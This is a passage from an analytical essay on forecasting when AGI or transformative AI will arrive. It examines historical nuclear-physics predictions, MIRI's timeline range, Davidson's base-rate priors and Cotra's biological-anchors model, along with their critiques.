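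Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech in the newspapers. In *England 1933*, a transcript of his recollections, he describes crossing a street soon afterwards and realising that an element which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. He didn't know which element would do this. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. Few other physicists were interested.

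In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says that after experiments on indium also failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. His letter is dated 21 December 1938. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the discovery he needed, that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the Wright story, because Szilard had foreseen the breakthrough five years earlier and gave up on it within days of the decisive result.

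Physicists had evidence of fission for years before they recognised it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in 1934 but mistook the products for new, heavier elements. Hahn and Strassmann hardly believed their own result. Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission* quotes them as worrying that "a series of strange coincidences" had misled them.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Szilard could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. The letter gives no date for a bomb, but it does say that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium seemed almost certain to be possible "in the immediate future". Fermi's team achieved one in December 1942. Some of the delay had little to do with physics. Szilard recalled that from the end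 of June 1939 until the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran a single experiment on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. The government had promised the researchers $6,000, and they were waiting for it. Even someone who had known all the physics in advance could not have worked out the date from the physics alone.

Fermi's estimate concerned only whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, which would make a chain reaction possible. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from Szilard's idea of 1933 to Fermi's reaction, "Nuts!", and his explanation that he meant a "remote possibility" of about 10%. But by Szilard's account, the exchange took place in early 1939, after the discovery of fission, and Fermi had already thought of a chain reaction independently. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw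 the neutrons on 3 March 1939.

Fermi had named no year, and one result can't show that his 10% estimate was unreasonable, although "Nuts!" suggests that he hadn't taken the idea very seriously. Yudkowsky also remembers him saying a year later that useful energy from fission was fifty years off, but says he has lost the reference. If Fermi did say this, he got the timing wrong. He was also too optimistic at least once. A few months after the neutron experiment, he and Szilard concluded that a mixture of uranium and ordinary water would sustain a chain reaction, but a visitor, George Placzek, showed them that it would not.

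Physicists as a profession made the clearest misjudgement of timing in the nuclear story. Badash and colleagues studied physicists' reactions to fission in 1939 and found that most considered its use too distant to think through carefully. They assumed that any weapon would be made by the next generation, but the first was built within six years.

### Which calls are easy?

These cases raise a problem for the claim that a breakthrough can be foreseen. Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist and Fermi was one of the best, yet both misjudged feasibility, which is supposed to be easier to judge than timing. Rutherford had once reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration had been feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1972 French scientists found that it had happened nearly two billion years earlier, when a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon,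 sustained natural chain reactions.

Feasibility is easier to predict when nature provides a visible example. Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars stay hot by fusing hydrogen into helium, which made fusion look possible in principle. Human brains show that matter can be arranged to think as well as a person, though not that anyone can build something much better. None of these examples helps with timing. Watching birds would not have helped anyone predict whether the first airplane would fly in 1903 or 2003. So the claim that feasibility is easier to predict than timing holds up well for human-level AI, but less well for breakthroughs in general, which may have no such example.

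### Early surprises and late ones

Yudkowsky chose cases in which the breakthrough came sooner than experts expected. These cases show that experts often call a breakthrough distant shortly before it happens. How much weight their doubts deserve also depends on how often they say the same thing when the breakthrough really is distant.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that experts call a breakthrough distant in 60% of cases when it is less than five years away, and in 95% of cases when it is further off. Someone who starts with a 20% chance that it is less than five years away, and then hears experts call it distant, should lower the chance to about 14%:

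0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The experts' doubts would be uninformative only if the two percentages were equal. A collection of breakthroughs that came earlier than expected can help estimate the 60%, but not the 95%.

Many technologies have also taken longer than expected. MIRI itself mentions fusion power, which people have expected within twenty years for the past fifty, and self-driving cars, whose rare failures have taken a surprisingly long time to fix. Badash and colleagues quote early enthusiasts for atomic energy. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and in 1932 newspaper stories promised the end of "irksome manual labour". If the history of fission started with these hopes, fission would seem to have arrived late.

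Early and late arrivals both support the claim that breakthroughs are hard to time, but they don't show that any particular one is coming soon. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2017, when he said that people had called flight decades away both when it was close and when it was decades away, and had happened to be right in the latter case. He thought the best forecasters would have said "could be tomorrow, could be decades" in both situations.

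Experts still disagreed widely about dates after the atomic bomb had shown that the physics worked. Time's *Atoms for Horsepower* collected estimates of when atomic energy would provide useful power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, said decades. The physicist John Wheeler said three to ten years, and others said about ten, or 15 to 25. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit a few bulbs in December 1951, and a Soviet plant began supplying a power grid in 1954, so Wheeler was about right. When these estimates were made, the work was already much closer to an engineering project, and some people could date it reasonably well, but a reader of the article had no obvious way to tell that Wheeler was a better guide than Groves.

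### Is MIRI's range a date after all?

MIRI's researchers would not be surprised if someone developed ASI in two or five years, but they would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. They wrote this in October 2024 or later, so the twenty years end in late 2044 at the earliest.

This is a dated prediction because it gives a range of years. It can also fail, since MIRI would have to admit surprise if no one had built ASI by the mid-2040s. The strength of the claim depends on what "surprised" means. Suppose an outcome is surprising if its probability is below *s*, and set the probability that no one has built ASI after 20 years at *s*. If the annual hazard rate is constant, it equals 1 − s^(1/20), which also determines the median arrival time.

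| Chance of no ASI after 20 years (*s*) | Hazard rate per year | Median wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9% | 4.6 years | 26% | 53% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 6.0 years | 21% | 44% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 8.6 years | 15% | 33% |

All three rows fit MIRI's statement that two or five years would be no surprise. The medians are quite short, which may surprise readers who took "we don't know when" to mean that the date could be anything. But the medians assume a constant rate, which MIRI doesn't assert. If the rate starts low and rises, the median could be 12 or 15 years and the statement would still hold. The only conclusion that holds for every possible pattern is that the median is less than 20 years.

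The best defence of MIRI's position is that a forecaster who makes a loose judgement claims less than one who calculates a year. MIRI says that no sophisticated formal method can calculate when ASI will arrive, and describes its own range as a guess based on how much recent advances have improved AI. Many different paths of progress would fit that range. A forecaster who derives 2033 from a formula is also claiming that the formula contains the right quantities and that ASI corresponds to a certain value of them. MIRI considers attempts to identify such values almost purely speculative, and Yudkowsky has criticised a well-known calculation based on biological brains on similar grounds.

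MIRI also has reason to distrust published forecasts that name a year. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from 2049 to 2037 between 2021 and 2022, and to 2033 a year later. It has moved much less since, and was October 2032 in July 2026.

This defence is a sound objection to calculating a single year, but not to giving a wide probability distribution. A forecaster who gives an 80% interval of 2 to 45 years may be just as uncertain as MIRI, and the forecast is easier to check. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows whether ASI is imminent or far off. MIRI also says it would be surprised if ASI took more than twenty years, which is a stronger claim because it implies that a long delay is unlikely, and it needs separate evidence.

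Yudkowsky's question to the panel can also be reversed. A forecaster who would be surprised to see no ASI in twenty years could be asked to name the most modest achievement whose absence in two years would surprise them. MIRI doesn't name one. It says that no observation or theory rules out ASI within a year, and that none rules out language models ceasing to improve while researchers struggle to find something better. Both statements may be true, but they make it hard to tell before the 2040s whether MIRI's judgement is going wrong.

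MIRI doubts there will be a long delay, mainly because of the scale of the effort. Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars and employing tens of thousands of researchers and engineers, who will try other approaches if the current ones stall. Innovations as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, don't come every year, but MIRI expects more of them, and more often as the effort grows. This argument depends on how often research succeeds, which could in principle be checked by counting such innovations.

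## The view that base rates can supply the odds for each year

A base rate is the frequency of an event in past cases. Insurers price cover for a house that has never burned down by using the rate at which other houses have. Dividing past successes by attempts can't give the right odds for AGI. Nobody has built it, so the calculation would put next year's chance at zero, as it would have for every invention until the year someone made it.

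Forecasters can get around this by using comparable research efforts, some of which succeeded. They can also treat the failures as evidence about an unknown hazard rate, since the evidence for a low rate grows from weak after a few failed years to strong after a thousand. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined the two approaches. The probabilities he calculated are degrees of belief that he considered reasonable on limited evidence, not physical chances like those of an atom decaying.

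### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The same assumptions work for a run of failures if *p* is the chance of success in each trial.

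The rule can be derived without calculus. A mark is placed at random on a line, and *p* is its distance from the left end as a fraction of the line's length. Each trial adds another random point and succeeds if that point lands to the left of the mark, which has probability *p*. After *n* failures, the mark is the leftmost of *n* + 1 points. The next trial succeeds only if its point lands further left, making it the leftmost of *n* + 2. Each point is equally likely to be the leftmost, and the order of the earlier points does not affect where the new one ranks, so the chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2). By the same reasoning, after *n* sunrises the chance of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

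The formula amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and then dividing successes by trials as usual.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) began by applying the rule to AGI unchanged. Historians usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so he counted 64 years without AGI by the start of 2020. The rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2020 and about a 20% chance by 2036.

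Davidson thought these figures far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. The rule leaves out the common knowledge that ambitious research rarely succeeds at once. He compares using it to noticing that a new building has stood for a month and concluding that it will probably stand for about another month.

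### Setting the odds for the first year

Davidson kept the imaginary success but changed the number of imaginary failures. With 299 imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first trial is 1/300, and after *n* real failures it is 1/(300 + *n*). His general formula is 1/(*g* + *n*/*v*), where *g* is the inverse of the first-trial probability and *v* is the number of imaginary successes.

The value of *v* determines how quickly failure lowers the odds. If someone starts with a chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if *v* is 1, to 1/1,100 if *v* is 0.1, and only to 1/110 if *v* is 10. Davidson found the drop much too large when *v* is 0.1 and much too small when it is 10, and mostly used 1.

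He set the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
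| Technologies that transform work and society | An assumed two cases in history, with the odds each year in proportion to technological progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | An assumed ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one open conjecture in 170 resolved each year | About 1/170 | Least |

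Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and chose 1/300 as his central figure, which gives a field a 25% chance of success in its first century.

The odds for several years follow from the odds for one. Let *N* be *g* + *n*, with one imaginary success. The chance of failing next year is (*N* − 1)/*N*, the chance of failing again the year after is *N*/(*N* + 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions for *m* years gives (*N* − 1)/(*N* + *m* − 1), because the other terms cancel. The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*N* + *m* − 1).

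The period from 1956 to the end of 2026 contains 71 trials. Counting all of them as failures assumes that nobody builds AGI in the last months of 2026. It also assumes that the systems some people already call AGI fall short of Davidson's definition, which requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

| First-trial probability | *N* | Chance of 71 straight failures | Chance of success in the next 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
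|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 73 | 1.4% | 12% | 72 |
| 1/100 | 171 | 58% | 5.6% | 170 |
| 1/300 | 371 | 81% | 2.6% | 370 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,071 | 93% | 0.9% | 1,070 |

A first-trial probability of 1/2 is 50 times as high as one of 1/100, but the resulting chance for the next decade is only about twice as high. With one trial a year since 1956, even an extremely high first-trial probability can't raise that chance much above 12%.

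The failures matter much less to someone who was sceptical from the start, lowering a first-trial probability of 1/300 only to 1/371. On these assumptions, researchers' 70 years without success are weak evidence that AGI is far off, though people often argue from them that it must be. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 1% must have thought in 1956 that it would probably take something like a thousand years.

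Each year without a result also lengthens the median wait by a year, so the median date moves back by two years, rather than the one year in the example of a constant 5% a year.

A forecaster who is unsure which row is right can average them, but must also update the weights. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to assumptions of 1/2, 1/100 and 1/300. The failures since then would have been very surprising under the first assumption and quite likely under the other two, so the weights should now be about 1%, 41% and 58%. The combined ten-year chance is then 3.9%, rather than the 6.8% given by the original weights.

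### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take, and because research usually has diminishing returns.

To set the odds for these smaller trials, he assumed that a field growing at a typical rate should get the same forecast as before. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, while publication counts suggested a growth rate of 11% for AI. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many 1% increases as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about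 40. The longer record of failure lowers the chance of success, but the extra future trials raise it by more, so the chance by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

Davidson's third kind of trial was a 1% increase in the most computation used to develop a single AI system. This made his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to counting trials only from when enough computation to run a human brain first became affordable. Some forecasters instead derive a year directly from the computing power that AGI might need. Davidson's range for the cost of the largest training run by 2036 was $100 million to $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million, so at least the bottom of that range was too low.

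For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then updated the weights on the failures to date. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More cautious inputs gave 1% by 2036 and 5% by 2100, while more aggressive inputs gave 18% and 35%. He chose 2036 to compare his estimate with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6%.

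### How long conjectures stay open

Of the four classes, mathematics has the best data and is the closest to pure research. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020.

Nobody knows how long open conjectures will stay open, but leaving them out would make conjectures look easier to resolve than they are. To include them, AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each age, it compares the number of conjectures resolved with the number still open just before. A conjecture posed 60 years ago that is still open counts towards the figures for its first 60 years and is left out of the figures for later ages.

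The resulting curve suggests that half of notable conjectures remain open after roughly a century. The best-fitting exponential has a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year (1 − 0.5^(1/117)). That gives Goldbach's conjecture about a 13% chance of being resolved from 2027 through 2050. On this curve, about 19% of conjectures would stay open for as long as Goldbach's has, so its age isn't very unusual.

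An exponential curve also means that old conjectures are as likely to be solved in a given year as new ones, whereas Davidson's formula implies that the odds decline with each failure. If some conjectures were much harder than others, mathematicians would tend to solve the easy ones first and then slow down. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians made up for this, or perhaps the famous conjectures are similar in difficulty. There are too few cases at the far end of the curve to tell.

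Bergal warns of several biases. The estimated rate would be too high if people are more likely to remember old conjectures that someone solved, and too low if conjectures become famous because they are hard. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so 1 in 170 is a rough figure even for mathematics.

The rate may also be changing. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the community that grew up around mathematician Thomas Bloom's website for problems posed by Paul Erdős. One of its most active members, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support, took six months off in 2024 to do mathematics, partly because he saw how capable language models were becoming. Scientific American reports that the models mostly helped with Erdős problems by searching the literature, but that in at least two cases a model proved an unsolved result with little human input.

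Most of these problems are much less famous than the ones on the AI Impacts list, so faster progress on them doesn't establish a new rate for notable conjectures. But the historical rate comes from centuries when people did all the work, and that rate will become a poor guide if AI systems take over much of the work.

### Which class, and since when?

A 40-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to two groups with very different death rates. Neither rate is obviously the right one for that person, which philosophers call the reference class problem. An insurer can reduce this problem by finding enough people who both smoke and run marathons. Forecasters can't do the same for AGI, because narrowing the class to attempts to build AGI leaves only one case, which hasn't succeeded.

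The reviewers of Davidson's report suggested several other reference classes. One was ancient ambitions that are very hard to achieve, such as immortality, teleportation, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. Another was the time between when a technology is conceived and when it is built, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson didn't work out what first-trial probabilities these would imply.

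Davidson's most informative class is a list of 11 successes, so it can show how long successful fields took but not how many fields never reached their goal. He tried to allow for this in his cautious estimate of 1/300, but the size of the allowance was a judgement. Raising the estimate from 1/1,000 to 1/100 changes the answer about sixfold, even with the same start date.

Assuming a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one trial a year, Davidson estimated a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 if he counted from 2000, 8.9% from 1956, and 3.3% from 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols. Someone could argue for counting from 5000 BC because people have wanted to automate work since then, which would reduce the chance to 0.2%. But this treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years before 1956 by population,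 economic growth or technological progress, those seven millennia counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the chance was 4% to 5%. Very early start dates therefore matter less than they seem to, though the choice between 1956 and 2000 still makes a difference.

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's online introduction to his work, proposes a different starting assumption that gives earlier dates. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever becomes interested will do so during the last doubling. A person chosen at random from this group should therefore expect AGI within one doubling time.

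This argument assumes that the people now asking when a breakthrough will come are a random sample of everyone who will ever ask, which nobody can check. It also gives a similar answer for any fast-growing field, however hard its goal. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by about 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. If interest in AI timing grew equally fast, it doubled in less than four years, and someone using the argument in 2018 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2022. AGI did not arrive by then, but one miss at even odds doesn't refute the argument.

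### What the odds leave out

Davidson described his method by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much computation they used, and that AGI still doesn't exist. They would never hear about Deep Blue or ChatGPT. A forecaster who relied on this method alone would give the same odds in a year of rapid progress as in a year when every project had stalled, if the inputs were the same.

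Davidson accepted this as a limitation. In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high because AI systems were still so far from AGI. Many forecasters now think the evidence suggests such figures are too low. The Metaculus median for general AI falls in 2032, while the calendar-year calculation with 1/100 gives only a 5.6% chance by the end of 2036. The two use different definitions, but most of the gap must come from evidence that the calculation excludes.

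Knowing which steps remain would also change the odds. Davidson found that treating AGI as many separate discoveries raised his central calendar-year figure for 2036 only from 4.2% to 6.9%, as long as he kept the chance of success within the first century the same and didn't assume that any particular number of discoveries remained. The figure rises because needing many discoveries makes early success unlikely, which shifts probability into later decades. Knowing that three independent discoveries are still missing gives a much lower figure. Even with Laplace's optimistic rule for each, the chance of making all three by 2036 was about 0.2³, or 0.8%. Base rates are therefore most useful when a forecaster can't tell how many steps remain.

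Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, attempts that each have the same chance of success. A reader commenting on another copy of the explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that nobody can clearly identify a "first trial" or give it a sensible probability, and called the method "useless".

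The trials are only a way of building a distribution over how long AGI will take. They don't require research to resemble repeated rolls of a die, and the objection is right that it doesn't. Davidson could use monthly trials instead of yearly ones without changing the forecast, provided he kept the chance of AGI over, say, the first 20 years the same. He also argued that other reasonable distributions with the same inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he didn't consider this argument conclusive. The first-trial probability is a much larger source of uncertainty than the shape of the distribution.

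### One number for deep uncertainty

A person who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance, and a person who knows only that it may be biased, with no idea which way, will often give the same number despite knowing much less. Critics of single probabilities argue that a forecaster as ignorant as the second person should not give one.

Davidson's method does distinguish between these two people, because they would respond differently to new evidence. After ten tails in a row, the first would still put the chance of heads at 50%, while the second, using Laplace's rule, would put it at 1/12. The method represents this difference by the number of imaginary successes, which is high for someone confident about the rate.

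This answers only part of the objection. Laplace's rule assumes that every value of *p* is equally likely, a definite claim that complete ignorance doesn't justify. Defenders of *imprecise probability* say the forecaster should use a set of starting assumptions and report the range of results. With first-trial probabilities from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the calendar-year calculation gives a ten-year chance of 0.9% to 5.6%. Allowing every first-trial probability between 0 and 1 widens the range to between 0% and just over 12%.

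A range more accurately reflects what the reference classes support, but it is harder to act on. Someone who would change a research plan if the chance exceeded 3% can't tell from a range of 0.9% to 5.6% whether to change it. The lower end of the wider range also stays at zero however much evidence comes in, because some first-trial probability is always low enough to outweigh the evidence. Davidson compromised by giving a central estimate and a wide range, and by stressing that both depended on highly subjective judgements. His 8% deserves much less confidence than an insurer's 8% based on thousands of similar houses.

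### A starting point for other evidence

Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using evidence about AI itself, not as a final forecast. He expected people with strong evidence of that kind to rely less on the base rates. This is the best reply to the complaint that he ignored visible progress, because a forecaster needs an initial estimate of the odds before judging how far new evidence should change it.

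How strong that evidence has to be also depends on the starting point. A 5.6% chance of AGI over the next ten years means odds of about 17 to 1 against, so to raise it to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 17 times as likely if AGI arrives in that time as if it doesn't. Starting from 2.6%, the evidence has to be about 37 times as likely. Rapid improvement on many kinds of task might be strong enough, but an impressive demonstration is not if it would be almost as likely were AGI 50 years away.

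A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If growth in computing power has already raised the odds by adding trials, it can't raise them again as a separate sign of progress.

Nobody can tell from the mathematics alone whether a starting point of this kind is any good. Davidson suggested testing whether his method would have given well-calibrated odds for the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, but left this for future research. The list would have to come from documents of the time and include the technologies that never arrived, or it would have the same bias as his 11 successes.

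## The view that measured trends point to a year

Base rates ignore what AI systems can already do. Forecasters who rely on trends start from it. They take a quantity that people have measured for years, such as the computation that goes into training the largest models, and ask when it will reach a level that they think amounts to the predicted capability. The calculation needs only the quantity's present value, its growth rate and this target level. If growth is steady:

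years to wait = ln(target level ÷ present value) ÷ ln(growth factor per year)

Grok 4, a model from xAI, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a target of 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times as many, is 4.7 years away. A target ten times higher adds only 1.4 years. The method's main attraction is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the target without moving the date much. Errors in the growth rate are more serious because they lengthen or shorten the whole wait. At threefold a year, 10³⁰ operations would be 6.9 years away.

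The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in 1988. From what neuroscientists knew about the retina, he estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so he was nearly right about the trend, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

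### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential trend forecast of the early 2020s, a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked when a developer might first be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. In the post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that the report might contain errors and asked readers not to spread its key graphs without the rest of the report.

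Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra estimated the target level indirectly. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it had taken to "train" a brain. That question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What training a transformative model takes | Median number of operations | Weight |
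|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that computes as much per second as a brain and gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
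| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The lifetime anchor started at about 10²⁷ operations. Cotra raised it because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because such a low figure implied a fair chance that systems that already existed were transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm.

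For the three neural network anchors, the number of operations depends on how much the model computes per second, how many examples it learns from, and how long each example is. Cotra measured the length of an example by its "effective horizon", the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. One sentence may be enough if the model is answering true-or-false questions about that sentence, but if it is learning to run a company, the results of a decision may take years to appear. The horizon could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

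She then used three trends to estimate when somebody could afford so much computation:

- Hardware price: the cost of an operation halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen roughly a millionfold.
- Spending: developers rapidly increase their budgets until 2025, then double them every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- Algorithmic progress: better methods halve the number of operations needed every two to three years.

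Hardware prices and spending determine how many operations a developer can buy, and algorithmic progress reduces how many are needed for a given level of performance. Forecasters often combine all three into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.

Under Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The 80% interval ran from 2031 to some time after 2100.

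### Objections to the anchors

Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021, in an imagined dialogue that begins with Moravec. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of computing power but almost no information about the other two. To show why one good trend isn't enough, Yudkowsky proposed a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of this law couldn't use it to date the end of the world, because nobody knows the current minimum.

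Yudkowsky also doubted that the brain's use of a resource indicates how much of it an AI needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected researchers to find a better method long before they could afford the brute-force one, so his expected date was earlier than Cotra's.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. The idea is that training one giant model with the methods of 2020 is an unusually crude route to transformative AI, so any better route would bring the date forward. Epoch AI calls the year in which the crude route becomes affordable a "soft upper bound". This is a fair reply to the objection that researchers will find a better route, but it doesn't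 help if the crude one would never work, or if regulation or a shortage of data delayed it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary of the method, Karnofsky considered it less trustworthy than models of the climate or the spread of COVID-19, but the best available way to estimate the date.

David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he objected to averaging across rival anchors because the six medians span 13 orders of magnitude and at most one of them can be close to the truth. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model mostly amounted to an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image recognition.

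A comment by David Schneider-Joseph in *Open Thread 422* raises a problem that earlier reviewers may have missed. Cotra judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. Those comparisons have little to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have suggested much the same figure in 2000 or 2040. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they become about 3.5 billion times as efficient in 20 years, so it matters a great deal which year's algorithms the estimate describes.

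### What the 2020 report got wrong

Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier within two years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons were that AI had advanced surprisingly fast, that training on short tasks might be enough, and that a less capable system might count as transformative. She also admitted that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days in 2020.

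Scott Alexander, a blogger who had written about the dispute in 2022, revisited it in early 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and hardware prices, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her main mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's later data showed a 3-fold gain. Because of this and some smaller errors, Cotra's and Davidson's models implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

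A simplified calculation shows how the growth rate of effective compute affects the date. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. If it grew 10.7-fold a year, it would take about 11 years and reach the anchor in 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to higher anchors.

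Cotra's source for algorithmic progress had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on a transformative model because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system has yet performed. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. But even the 16-month figure, used unchanged, would have given only about 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3-fold. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. In 2022, a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked about newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year.

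Alexander thought the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and using only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He also thought Yudkowsky had so far been wrong to expect a new paradigm to invalidate the calculation, but was right that the date would probably be earlier than 2050.

There is no agreement that transformative AI has arrived, so Alexander could judge Cotra's median only against newer forecasts. He cites John Crox, who put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 version of the model and got a date of 2030, which many people in 2026 also expected. With corrected inputs, then, the model matches current opinion, but current opinion may also be wrong. Cotra's 2022 revision also moved the median ten years earlier, for reasons largely unrelated to the input Alexander blames. When a model has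 several uncertain inputs, more than one combination of them can often produce a plausible date.

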